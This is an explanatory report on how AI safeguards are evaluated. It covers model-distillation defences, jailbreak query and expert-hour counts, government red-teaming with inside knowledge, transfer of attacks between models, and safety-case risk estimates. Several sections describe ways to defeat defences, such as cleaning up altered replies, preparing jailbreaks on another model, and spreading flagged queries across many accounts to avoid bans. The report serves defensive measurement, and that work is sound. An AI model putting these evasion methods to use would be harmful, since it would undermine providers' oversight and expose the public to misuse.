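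*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* found that seven evaluations of distillation defences had all assumed an attacker who sends each prompt once and trains on whatever comes back. The paper separates the number of queries from the number of different prompts, which these evaluations had combined. For example, an attacker with 5,231 mathematics problems can send some of them more than once.

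In the paper's tests, the attackers cleaned up the replies on their own computers, which recovered much of the lost accuracy without extra queries or any knowledge of the defence. When they could also send twice as many queries as they had prompts, the student models at the defence's three weakest settings did almost as well as they would have without the defence. At those settings, the defence therefore roughly doubled the number of queries needed.

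At stronger settings, attackers need more queries, but honest users also get more wrong answers. If the altered model is right half the time, a user needs two tries on average to get a correct answer. The paper gave its attackers as many tries as such a user would need, and at the stronger settings their students recovered almost completely. A query limit strict enough to stop these attackers would also stop the honest user. The students' accuracy rose by about another five percentage points when the attackers could use an input option that some companies offer and others have withdrawn.

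Allouah and colleagues kept the queries the same and changed only how the student used the replies. Their adaptive student gave more weight to replies that seemed more helpful for learning. They also proposed a defence that needs less compute, product of experts, which blends the original model's word choices with those of a smaller model. The table shows the results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

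| Defence | Original model's accuracy | Ordinary student | Adaptive student | Time to write replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Product of experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Antidistillation sampling lowered the ordinary student's score by 23 percentage points but the adaptive student's by only 5. With a success threshold of 50 percent, the defence would have held against the ordinary student but failed against the adaptive one after the same number of queries. The difference between the two defences under adaptive attack is small compared with the variation between runs, so it doesn't show which is stronger.

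Neither study tested an attacker who designed the whole attack around the defence. The clean-up and the weighting are general techniques. Allouah and colleagues call the leakage they measured a lower bound because a more capable attacker could do at least as much. *DistillGuard* (2026), which compares several defences, tests only a naive attacker and describes its results as upper limits on the protection those defences offer.

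*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) goes further by considering an attacker who notices the odd style of the replies and rewrites them before training. Rewriting with an older paraphrasing model did not undo the defence. By the paper's own account, that model is not a good substitute for a modern attacker, so the result is only modest support for the defence.

The US agencies recommend subtly altering replies to suspected copiers. Unlike the tested defences, this would spare most honest users. But the agencies report that Chinese companies check the replies they collect for signs of such countermeasures, so a test that trains a student model on unchecked replies would probably overstate the benefit.

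### Detection in use

Detection systems look for patterns across many requests and accounts. A single request for help with data analysis looks normal, but tens of thousands of near-identical requests from hundreds of coordinated accounts do not. Anthropic also looks for shared payment methods and synchronised timing, and blocks requests it confidently links to copying.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, reports that early evidence suggests the company's new methods have cut the data harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the same reduction as a ratio, 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens.

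These figures come from real attackers with a strong incentive to get around the defences, so they are more realistic than figures from a laboratory test with a naive student. Such attackers adapt quickly. When Anthropic banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic soon moved to another group.

But a tenfold drop in harvested data doesn't mean that copying takes ten times as many queries. The attackers may have sent fewer requests or turned to another company's model, as Zhipu did when it found Claude Fable's safeguards too strong. They may also have found ways to query the model that Anthropic can't monitor. CNAS notes that Amazon promises its cloud customers not to share their inputs and outputs with model developers. To measure the increase in effort, Anthropic would need to know how many queries the attackers sent for each useful reply before and after the change, including queries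 it failed to detect.

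## Why "the attacker knows the design" means less for AI systems

Attackers can do better if they know how a defence works, whether they want a harmful answer or a copy of the model. Chip evaluators therefore follow Kerckhoffs's principle and assume that the attacker knows the design, and AI security researchers have borrowed this assumption. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) cites the principle to explain why most tests of earlier systems, such as image classifiers, gave the attacker full access to the model. Full access to a language model helps an attacker less than one might expect.

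### Description, weights and the best attack

"Knowing the design" of an AI system can mean three different things:

- having a description of the defence, such as a list of its filters and the rules they apply
- holding the model's weights, which is another name for its parameters
- being able to work out an attack close to the best one possible.

A worst-case test needs somebody who can find a near-best attack, but the tester can hand over only a description or the weights.

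On a well-documented chip, a description of the design helps an attacker a lot. Bronchain and Standaert learned where to look from ANSSI's published code, although it didn't lead them to the best attack.

A language model has no comparable code for refusing. Its developers train it on examples of requests to refuse, and the training adjusts billions of numbers until the model refuses most such requests. The developers can read every number, but none of them is a rule for refusing, so nobody can look up which requests the model will fail to refuse.

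Researchers do have partial accounts. Rando and colleagues describe work that looks for patterns in a model's internal activity that precede a harmful reply and uses them to block it. Similar detectors for altered images eventually failed against newer attacks, and other researchers have already shown that those for language models don't reliably prevent bad behaviour.

The safeguards around the model are more like a chip, because engineers decided which filter runs first, what the policy prohibits and how confident a filter must be before it blocks a reply. A description of these choices can help an attacker much as a circuit diagram would. But the filters are usually trained models too, and they also have unexplained exceptions.

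### What the weights are worth

For image classifiers, the weights were nearly all an attacker needed. A slight change to a pixel changes the classifier's output slightly, so a program with the weights can calculate which changes bring the classifier closer to a mistake and repeat them until the label changes. Nasr and colleagues recall that these programs needed little computation and broke defences far more effectively than any person could. They consider this unusual because people, helped by software, find most of the best attacks in the rest of computer security.

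Text doesn't allow such small steps, because replacing one word can completely change a sentence's meaning. Harm also has no formula, so the program has to optimize a stand-in that is easier to calculate. Rando and colleagues describe the resulting search as extremely inefficient and not much better than random. Nasr and colleagues call such attacks "still unreliable" and generally recommend attacks that work directly on the text.

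Schwinn and colleagues point out that automated attacks typically succeed on well under 100 percent of requests, even when the model has no defence. One team came close to 100 percent by starting with human-designed prompts and improving them automatically.

The study of computing costs by Ehghaghi and colleagues compared GCG, which uses the model's weights, with JailBroken, which picks from eight templates. On the final version of Tulu 3, GCG needed about 20 times as much computation as JailBroken to reach 50 percent risk. Across all the models on which both attacks reached that level, GCG needed between 2 and 20 times as much.

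This comparison overstates the templates' advantage because it counts the computation GCG needed to find each prompt from scratch, but not the work people had already done to invent the templates. The order can also reverse if the tester counts queries, because a defended service receives only GCG's finished prompt.

Most attackers don't have the weights of a commercial model, so they would have to prepare the attack prompt on a different model. When Ehghaghi and colleagues tried this with two open models, the prompts GCG prepared on one succeeded on 15 percent of requests to the other.

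Having the weights can only lower the minimum number of queries an attacker needs, because someone who has them can still use templates or hire a skilled person. But nobody has a reliable way to use the weights to find the attack that achieves this minimum. A tester who grants full access and then runs only GCG may therefore report a higher number than an outsider with a web browser would need.

The weights matter far more when the attacker can run the model without the developer's service. Such an attacker can retrain the model until it stops refusing. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) did this to 22 open models to use them as attackers, and they describe safety training as rather shallow. For a model that anyone can download, queries-to-success is therefore a poor measure of what a determined person could do with it.

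### Testers who see inside the safeguards

There is good evidence that knowing how a defence works helps an attacker. For example, attacks on MELON did better once the attacking model knew how MELON worked. More evidence comes from developers who have shown government testers how their safeguards work, which is the closest AI has come to an open chip evaluation.

Anthropic described this work in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, and OpenAI in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, both published on 12 September 2025. UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, and CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST. The table compares what a worst-case chip evaluator has with what the two companies together provided.

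| | Worst-case chip evaluator | Government testers of AI safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Source code or circuit description | Safeguard architecture, content policies, known weaknesses |
| Practice | Identical device with known keys | Prototypes, and versions of the model with safeguards removed |
| Inner workings | Random numbers that the countermeasures use | Filter scores, and the written reasoning of the model that monitors conversations |
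| Switching defences off | Where the chip allows it | Some safeguards, and the system that bans accounts |
| Published result | Number of traces | Descriptions of weaknesses found |

Neither company lists the weights among the things it shared. The testers had a thorough description of the defences and a good place to practise attacks, and both companies say this access improved the results. Anthropic says its documentation let the testers concentrate on promising areas "rather than searching blindly". The testers found attacks tailored to its defences, and one led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of patching the single weakness. OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed reports from UK AISI and says some of the failures would have been much harder for outsiders to find.

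UK AISI agrees that in-depth access was necessary, and NIST confirms that it led to concrete security improvements. But all of them took part in the collaboration, and none has published a comparison with an equally skilled team that lacked access. Their accounts show that a description helps, but not how many queries it saves.

One episode shows that understanding a design does not immediately reveal the best attack on it. CAISI's early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, helped the team understand the architecture. The team later found two security flaws but initially thought that OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. After more analysis, the team combined the flaws with an attack on the AI agent, and the combination worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

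According to the GPT-5.6 system card from July 2026, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With the best jailbreak from these searches, the model completed 10 percent of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark despite the safeguards. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the model completed none of the tasks with the same jailbreak.

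UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in every round of testing, often within hours. Its testers saw the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policies and the filters' decisions as they happened. OpenAI worked to block each jailbreak the testers reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

OpenAI has the weights, knows its own safeguards and used enormous computing power, yet UK AISI kept finding new attacks quickly. This suggests that OpenAI's advantages weren't enough to find the best attack. The comparison isn't exact, because the two efforts may have faced different versions of the safeguards and UK AISI's testers had a great deal of help.

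The results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, were better for the defence. Four private testing firms could see which safeguard stage blocked each attempt, but none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own staff, who could read the model's reasoning and the internal policies, did find new jailbreaks that produced some help with writing attack software, and the company added protections against them. OpenAI says this access makes jailbreaks easier to find. The firms' failure is encouraging, but it is a censored result, and a different team might have succeeded.

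### A ceiling without a floor

A tester can specify what an attacker has, but not how inventive the attacker is. This limits what a query count can establish. Schwinn and colleagues explain that testers can rarely calculate a system's robustness exactly, so they try to find limits on either side of it. Applied to queries, their reasoning gives

*T*<sub>proved</sub> ≤ *T*\* ≤ *T*<sub>attack</sub>,

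where *T*\* is the fewest queries that any feasible attack needs. *T*<sub>attack</sub> is the count for the best attack anyone has tried, and acts as a ceiling. *T*<sub>proved</sub> is a floor, a number of queries below which somebody has proved that no attack can succeed.

Evaluators have both limits for simple chips. For the DES chip described earlier, information theory gives a minimum of about 60 traces and a real attack took 230, so a perfect attack could have reduced the number of traces by at most about three quarters. The limits are much further apart for masked chips, and evaluators can miss a much better attack, as they did with ANSSI's program. But they can at least estimate how much an attack could still improve.

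Researchers can sometimes prove a floor for an image classifier too, by showing that no change below a certain size will alter the label. Schwinn and colleagues write that most of these proof methods were already too slow for large sets of images, and that the size of language models and the complexity of language make the problem worse. Without a floor, if the best known attack on a filter takes 800 queries, a better one might take 700, or only one.

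Testers of language models also lack a check that was available for image classifiers. With an image classifier, a tester could let the attacker change the picture without limit. The attack should then always succeed, because the attacker can replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. If it failed, either something was wrong with the test or the defence was merely hiding the information that the attack relied on.

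Schwinn and colleagues explain that this check doesn't carry over, because automated attacks often fail to break a language model even when they are allowed to send any text. A tester therefore can't easily tell whether an attack failed because the defence is strong or because the attack is poor.

Schwinn and colleagues and Rando and colleagues independently reached similar conclusions in early 2025, and both groups recommend working on smaller, better-defined problems. Rando and colleagues mention the possibility of studying jailbreaks limited to adding a fixed amount of text before a request. A tester might have a realistic chance of finding the worst case for these jailbreaks.

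Rando and colleagues discuss the objection that real attackers won't respect such a limit, and that researchers have abandoned toy problems to deal with real ones. A floor for the restricted problem indeed wouldn't apply to an attacker who ignores the restriction. But they point out that a decade of work hasn't solved even the restricted problem for images. If researchers can't measure a defence against attackers whose options they have listed in full, there is less reason to trust their measurements against unlimited attackers.

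### Counts fall as attackers improve

The ceiling also falls over time. Panfilov and colleagues measured how much an attack's success depends on the attacker's ability. They had 22 retrained models attack 29 targets, including closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which gave more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The attackers used four published methods in which a language model writes the prompts, and made up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. The researchers kept the result of the best method for each pair, and measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, an exam covering many subjects.

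Models with higher exam scores were better attackers, and the relationship was close to a straight line. They were also harder targets. The highest success rate against a target fell slowly as its score approached that of the strongest attacker, and rapidly once it was above it. For each target, Panfilov and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × gap,

where *p* is the success rate and the gap is how far the attacker's ability exceeds the target's. This means that each equal step in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. If one step triples the odds, for example, three steps take the success rate from 25 to 50, 75 and then 90 percent.

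The effect on a query count can be large. Suppose the success rates are the chance of at least one success in 25 independent tries, each equally likely to succeed. A rate of 25 percent then means an attacker needs about 87 tries on average to succeed, and a rate of 90 percent means about 11. The same defence would appear about eight times weaker.

Four early Llama models are exceptions to the curve. They resisted attacks much better than their exam scores would predict, which Panfilov and colleagues take as a sign that heavy safety training can keep a model secure for longer. Only open models could be retrained as attackers, so no attacker in the study was as capable as the strongest targets. The low success rates against those targets partly reflect the limits of the available attackers.

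A query count should therefore come with a date and the name of the attacking model. Even a fixed amount of computing power doesn't make two tests equivalent. OpenAI reports that newer attacking systems, such as its own GPT-Red, allow more effective testing for the same budget. The company's 200,000 processor-hours of measured testing on Astra may have been a tougher test than the same number of hours would have been a year earlier. (That figure also leaves out the computation used by the attacking models.)

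Panfilov and colleagues predict that attackers whose ability stays the same, such as people, will eventually become ineffective against more capable models. UK AISI's success against GPT-5.6 suggests this hasn't happened yet for experts with inside information. But those experts are an imperfect test of the prediction, because they also build automated tools that improve their attacks.

### Defences that change

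A bank card's countermeasures usually stay the same after the bank issues it, so its trace count stays valid. The company that runs an AI model can change its safeguards overnight. Rando and colleagues note that developers often update closed models without announcing it and block particular attacks soon after someone reports them. This protects users, but a researcher who repeats the test later may be testing a different system.

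This can happen even to testers who work with the developer. The Decoder reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but UK AISI couldn't verify the final configuration. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the earlier configuration and is only a rough guide to the final one.

A developer can also change how many queries an attacker needs without retraining anything. Anthropic describes an adjustable "safety margin" in the filters that screen requests to its models. The filters block requests inside the margin as a precaution, although some are harmless. Anthropic made the margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for previous models. A larger margin probably raises the number of queries an attacker needs, but it also blocks more harmless requests. Query counts for two systems are therefore hard to compare unless the testers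 also report how many harmless requests each system blocked.

Changes like these quickly make old attacks obsolete. In the high-risk biology portion of OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, resisted 6 percent of attempts, while GPT-6 Astra resisted 97 percent. Astra may well be much safer, but the test is fixed, and OpenAI trained the model to resist jailbreaks.

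### The case for secrecy

OpenAI published only a summary of its safeguards report for GPT-5.6 because the full version contains information that could help attackers. The government testers' experience supports that decision, because if inside information helps them find jailbreaks, it would probably help attackers too.

Secrecy may also suit AI safeguards better than it suits chips, because an AI company can adjust a filter for all its users at once, while a bank can't easily replace a leaked card design. A leaked filter setting is more like a leaked key, in that the company can replace it. The argument is weaker for the model's tendency to refuse, which takes longer to retrain and can be studied by anyone who sends queries.

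Secret defences have a discouraging history. Schwinn and colleagues write that many image defences that researchers later broke had relied on obscurity. Rando and colleagues accept that secrecy and layered safeguards have clearly protected users, but they worry that the same measures prevent rigorous, repeatable tests. They cite other areas of security where keeping researchers out led to serious breaches.

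How much secrecy protects a system also depends on the defence. The search against MELON usually succeeded even without any information about the defence, so secrecy stopped only a minority of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. For defences that just add instructions to the prompt, Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with and without the defence, so an attacker would gain little from learning that such a defence was there.

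Giving the details only to trusted testers is a reasonable compromise, similar to how chip makers already work with Common Criteria laboratories. The public then has to rely on what the testers are allowed to publish. OpenAI supports outside assessors in publishing detailed work, but only after reviewing the text for confidentiality and accuracy.

A developer could publish two query counts, one from testers who know the safeguards and one from an equally skilled team that doesn't. The difference would show customers how much of the protection depends on secrecy, without giving away any secrets.

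## What a query count leaves out once a system is deployed

Even a count from testers who know every safeguard covers only one attack on one version of a system. Once the system is public, other people can reuse the attack, and the company can notice it and respond. A chip tester can mostly ignore both, because the tester wants one key from one device and the device doesn't react.

### Changing keys and patching filters

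A recovered key usually works on only one device, and only until somebody changes the key. Changing keys regularly also protects a chip that leaks, because traces of an old key don't help against an independently generated new one. If an attack needs 2,000 traces and the system changes its key after every 500 encryptions, the attacker gets at most 500 traces of each key. The scheme in *Quantum-enabled framework for the Advanced Encryption Standard in the post-quantum era* changes the key after a set amount of data or a set time, whichever comes first. The chip still leaks while each key is in use, so the scheme doesn't replace countermeasures.

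An attack that normally needs 2,000 traces may occasionally succeed with 500. If the chance of that is one in a thousand for each key, an attacker who records 500 traces under each of 1,000 keys has a 63 percent chance of recovering at least one key. But a recovered key decrypts only the data encrypted with it.

Patching a safety filter, like changing a key, makes an attacker's discovery useless. But a new key is unrelated to the old one, while a patched model is nearly the same as before, much like a chip with one leaky step in its circuit repaired. An attacker who has learned which kinds of request the filter handles badly can therefore use that knowledge to look for another way through.

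The company also has to learn of a bypass before it can fix it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Old weaknesses can also return in a new model, so OpenAI retested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing.

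If a fix takes time, the company may have to withdraw the model. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the US government banned non-citizens from using Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, reportedly after Amazon found a jailbreak that let the model search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic couldn't tell citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended access for everyone. On 30 June, it announced the model's return with a new system for blocking jailbreaks. A company can't withdraw a model whose weights are public, because people run their own copies.

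### One bypass, many requests

Queries-to-success stops at the first success, but later uses of a universal jailbreak share the cost of finding it. If finding one took *N* queries, and people then use it *u* times a day for *d* days until the company patches it, the average number of queries per harmful answer is

1 + *N* / (*u* × *d*),

assuming it works every time. Suppose the search took 10,000 queries and people use the result 500 times a day. With a patch after one day, each harmful answer costs 21 queries on average. With a patch after 30 days, it costs fewer than two. The measured count is 10,000 in both cases, so the speed of patching can matter more than a large difference in the count.

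How long a jailbreak goes undiscovered also matters. An attacker who keeps it private and uses it rarely may escape notice for months, although fewer people then benefit from it.

### Attacks prepared on another model

An attacker can also test most candidate prompts on a model the company can't monitor. Ehghaghi and colleagues prepared prompts on one open model and used them against another, Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a closed commercial model. The prompts succeeded on 15 percent of requests. In each of up to ten steps, they tried 128 candidates on the first model and sent only the chosen prompt to Qwen3-8B. The target therefore received at most ten queries, even when more than a thousand candidates had been tried on the first model.

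The success rate rose quickly over the first few steps and then levelled off, which suggests that more preparation of the same kind would not have helped much.

The study is inconsistent about which model was used to prepare the prompts. The description of the method gives it as a version of Tulu 3 with 8 billion parameters, while the results repeatedly give it as Qwen2.5-0.5B. The results are probably right. If so, preparing the prompts took far less compute than it would have on Tulu 3, and the model used belongs to the same family as the target, which may have made the prompts more likely to work. The 15 percent is therefore good evidence that attacks can carry over between models, but a poor estimate of how often they do when the models are unrelated.

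Other evidence on whether attacks transfer between models is mixed. In Jain and colleagues' replays, attacks carried over to a different model in 12 percent of trials. A guest on CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* described jailbreaks that transferred directly from small open models to leading commercial systems, but an interview is much weaker evidence than a measured rate. Even a low transfer rate can be enough for an attacker who has many prepared prompts and needs only one to work.

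### Queries that the provider notices

The company that deploys an AI model receives all of an attacker's queries and can act on them, for example by banning the attacker. A chip can't respond this way to someone recording its power use, because the recording doesn't interfere with the encryption and the chip can't detect it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI responds to risky accounts. When an account reaches a set level of risk, an automated system reviews it more closely, and sometimes a person does too. OpenAI may then monitor the account more heavily, block more of its requests, or ban it. Businesses that build products on the model can attach an identifier to each customer's requests, so that OpenAI can act against one customer without cutting off the whole business. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI can also make the model refuse more requests from users it has flagged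 as high risk. A tester who uses a fresh account may therefore underestimate how many queries an attacker needs after earlier attempts have attracted attention.

*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) proposes counting flagged queries separately from all queries. It studies attacks on classifiers that screen out bad content, and argues that a flagged query is worse for the attacker than one the classifier lets through, because it can lead to a ban. In its tests, existing attacks made many flagged queries. The paper's modified attacks made 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer, but often needed many more queries in total.

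The two counts can rank attacks differently. In this made-up example, the company bans an account after five flagged queries.

| | Attack X | Attack Y |
|---|---|---|
| All queries before success | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Flagged queries before success | 300 | 10 |
| Accounts lost | 60 | 2 |

Attack X looks stronger than attack Y on query count alone, because it needs a fifth as many. But Y draws fewer flags, which makes it much more practical for someone who has trouble opening new accounts. A tester who reports only the query total would miss this advantage, and one who reports only the flags would miss that Y's 5,000 queries may exceed a usage limit or cost too much.

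The number of flagged queries depends on how well the monitor works. On a deliberately difficult test set, OpenAI's monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8 percent of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6 percent of the cybersecurity ones. At the cybersecurity rate, an attacker would get five harmful queries in a row past the monitor only about once in 3,600 tries, assuming each miss is independent of the others. Misses are unlikely to be independent, because an attacker who finds a kind of request that the monitor overlooks will keep using it, and the later queries may raise no flags.

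Bans also work less well against an attacker with many accounts. Spreading the 300 flagged queries of attack X over 75 accounts puts four on each, which is below the limit, so no account is banned. Using the accounts at the same time makes the attack faster, at least when the queries don't depend on each other's replies. A reply-adaptive attacker has to wait for some replies, but can still combine those from every account. The copying campaigns of 2026 used thousands of accounts, so this is a realistic option for well-funded attackers.

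The company can respond by linking accounts held by the same person or by checking identities, which makes new accounts harder to get. Lowering the limit is simpler but bans more honest users. Suppose a security researcher makes 100 legitimate queries a month and the monitor has a 5 percent chance of wrongly flagging each one. If five flags in a month trigger a ban, the researcher has a 56 percent chance of being banned each month. OpenAI acknowledges that acting against whole accounts is a coarse tool for work that can be either defensive or harmful, and offers verified defenders separate access.

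### Expert hours

Testers of commercial safeguards often report working time instead of queries. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak that made the system comply with a high share of biological misuse requests took an expert 10 minutes on the earlier system and more than seven hours on the later one, about 40 times as long.

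The expert needed only ten minutes to find and apply a vulnerability that was already public, while the seven hours included developing a new jailbreak. The ten-minute figure therefore leaves out the work of whoever discovered the vulnerability. If somebody published the new jailbreak, the next person might need only ten minutes for that system too. The later system was probably much better protected, but the factor of 40 is partly due to the extra work of developing a new attack.

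The time an attack takes also depends on what the attacker wants. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Developers have put much of their effort into biology, so a figure from that area is a poor guide to how well the model resists other attacks.

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI's six-hour attack on GPT-5.5 obtained prohibited content for every malicious cybersecurity query OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model acts over several turns. UK AISI's attacks on GPT-5.6 also often took only hours, but its testers had inside information.

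Anthropic's tests of its classifiers, which are filters that screen requests and replies, produced much larger totals. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first test, in which invited participants tried and failed to find one jailbreak that would make a guarded model answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic then opened a newer version to the public for a week, with eight questions. Four people got answers to all eight, though not all of them used a single jailbreak for every question.

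| System | Who tested it | What counted as success | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, 2024–25 | UK AISI expert | Universal jailbreak for biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Later system, 2024–25 | UK AISI expert | Universal jailbreak for biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | UK AISI experts | Answers to all the cybersecurity queries supplied | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | UK AISI, with inside information | Universal jailbreak for cybersecurity | Often within hours |
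| Anthropic's early classifiers | 183 invited participants | One jailbreak for ten questions | None in over 3,000 hours |
| Anthropic's later classifiers, 2025 | 339 members of the public | Answers to eight questions | Four people, in about 3,700 hours altogether |

The 3,000 hours are a total for 183 people, who spent about 16 hours each on average, so the figure doesn't mean that Anthropic's early classifiers were 400 times as strong as the system that lasted seven hours. If a successful attack took each person 20 hours of continuous progress, all would have failed after 16, however many took part. The early classifiers also refused many harmless requests, which made them harder to get past but less useful. For a fair comparison, a tester would need to report how long each person worked and how skilled they were.

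### Why hours don't convert into queries

Participants in Anthropic's public test held more than 300,000 chats in about 3,700 hours, or roughly 80 an hour. At that rate, seven hours would correspond to about 570 queries, but this conversion would be meaningless for another attack. A program can send 570 queries in minutes, while an expert may spend most of a day reading about the safeguards and writing software before sending ten.

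The same problem exists for chips. Bronchain and Standaert collected their 2,000 traces in about a minute, but they must have spent far longer understanding ANSSI's code well enough to use those traces, and the trace count doesn't include that work.

Attacks that take many queries and attacks that take many hours also call for different defences. A limit of 100 queries a day would delay an attack that needs 10,000 queries by months, unless the attacker had many accounts, but would barely affect the expert who needs ten. Publishing less about the safeguards might slow the expert down and make no difference to the program. A developer who knows only the hours or only the queries can't tell which defence would help.

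Money can serve as a common unit, but only once someone has put a price on an hour of skilled work. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that its testers found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 at an estimated cost below $14,000, while two other leading models cost less than $300 to jailbreak. UK AISI's quick success on GPT-5.6 doesn't necessarily conflict with this, because an ordinary attacker might be unable to hire people as skilled and well informed as AISI's testers at any price.

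### From hours to risk

A count of hours or queries doesn't show whether a system is safe enough to release. An attack that takes seven hours might put off someone who is merely curious, but not someone willing to spend six months on it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) proposes a way to turn measured effort into an estimate of harm. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one is for a hypothetical developer and covers attackers with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

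Experts first write a set of requests that represent the help such a person would need. A red team, hired to attack the system, then tries to get useful answers past the safeguards. Each tester's results form a curve of how many requests they had fulfilled after a given number of hours. This curve is more informative than the time to the first success because it shows whether later answers were as hard to get as the first.

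The developer measures the effect of bans separately. Testers keep their accounts during the main test, but each time they would have lost one, the developer adds the time needed to replace it to their total. Another team measures how long it takes to get a new account despite the identity checks. If a tester spends 20 hours on the attack and would have lost six accounts that each take three hours to replace, the total is 38 hours. The team can't try illegal methods, so experts have to estimate their effect.

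The next step combines these hours with estimates of how long people would persist. Expected harm per year is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the average damage from a success, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how much time people are willing to spend. Safeguards change *p*(*t*) by adding delay. If a person would have needed 30 days with an unprotected assistant and spends 150 days getting past the safeguards, they reach the same chance of success after 180 days. The risk the assistant adds is the harm with the protected assistant minus the harm with no assistant. (The printed formula for the harm with no assistant uses the success curve for the unprotected one, but the accompanying definitions show that this is a slip.)

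Suppose 100 people make an attempt each year, and half give up after 30 days and the other half after 180. The table compares two kinds of safeguard, using invented probabilities of success. The first adds five days of delay for every day of useful work. The second takes ten days to defeat, after which a universal jailbreak gets every answer without further delay.

| | Success within 30 days | Success within 180 days | Expected successes per year |
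|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 1% | 0.5 |
| Unprotected assistant | 2% | 10% | 6 |
| Five days' delay per day of work | 0% | 2% | 1 |
| Ten days' delay in total | 1% | 9.5% | 5.25 |

The first safeguard removes most of the added risk and the second removes very little, but a test that stopped at the first harmful answer might make the second look better because getting that answer takes ten days instead of five. This is a serious problem for using expert hours to measure safety. A universal jailbreak that takes seven hours to develop and keeps working hardly delays a project that lasts months. The UK AI Security Institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts, but a novice who finds the jailbreak online doesn't need to develop one.

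Clymer and colleagues try to account for conditions after deployment. Their red team may search the internet and buy jailbreaks, as a real attacker could, and the hypothetical developer patches known jailbreaks every 24 hours. In the test, the developer also patches a jailbreak once a tester has used it for as many requests as a real attacker would need in a day. Otherwise, a tester could use one jailbreak to finish the whole list of requests before the next patch.

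### Testing the safety case's assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the risk model and acknowledge that some are false. They argue that a developer can still err on the safe side by choosing values that overstate the risk. This works better for some assumptions than for others.

The estimate assumes that the assistant affects risk only by delaying attackers. Fear of a ban or a report to the police probably also discourages some people, so leaving it out makes the estimate more cautious. The estimate also assumes that attempts are independent, which is unlikely once people share jailbreaks. If the delays are right, sharing doesn't change the average, because the expected number of successes is the sum of everyone's chances whether or not the attempts are independent. But sharing does make very bad years more likely, which the average doesn't show.

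The model also assumes a fixed number of attempts per year. News of a working jailbreak could attract people who would not otherwise have tried, which would make the estimate too low unless the developer had allowed for them. The expert estimates may be the largest source of error. If experts put the number of attempts anywhere from 10 to 1,000 a year, the estimated harm varies a hundredfold, even if the red team measured its hours carefully.

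The safety case requires red-team members to be more skilled, on average, than the novices. This makes sense for attackers who work alone, but a published jailbreak comes from the best person who tried. If 20 testers each have a 5 percent chance of finding a universal jailbreak in a month, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of them will. If 2,000 outsiders each have only a 0.5 percent chance, at least one will almost certainly succeed. Clymer and colleagues recognise that a larger pool of attackers can weaken safeguards after release, so they want the red team to keep testing for as long as the model is available.

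The developer commits to restoring safety within one month of seeing the risk rise towards its limit. To check whether that is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. With their example values, the risk took three months to cross the limit because the attackers still had much work left. If the attackers' project were shorter, the developer would have less time to respond, and Clymer and colleagues say the argument probably fails for harms that an attacker could cause within days.

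Cybersecurity may be such a case. In the model, attackers make a fixed number of useful requests per day and gain little from making more. That is plausible for someone who has to do laboratory work between questions. But some of the jailbreaks UK AISI found in GPT-5.6 let it carry out long tasks by itself, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them. One successful bypass could then replace many separate requests, and the attacker could run several tasks at once. A developer would need to respond in much less than a month, and would have to measure how much work an attacker can get done before a patch or a ban.
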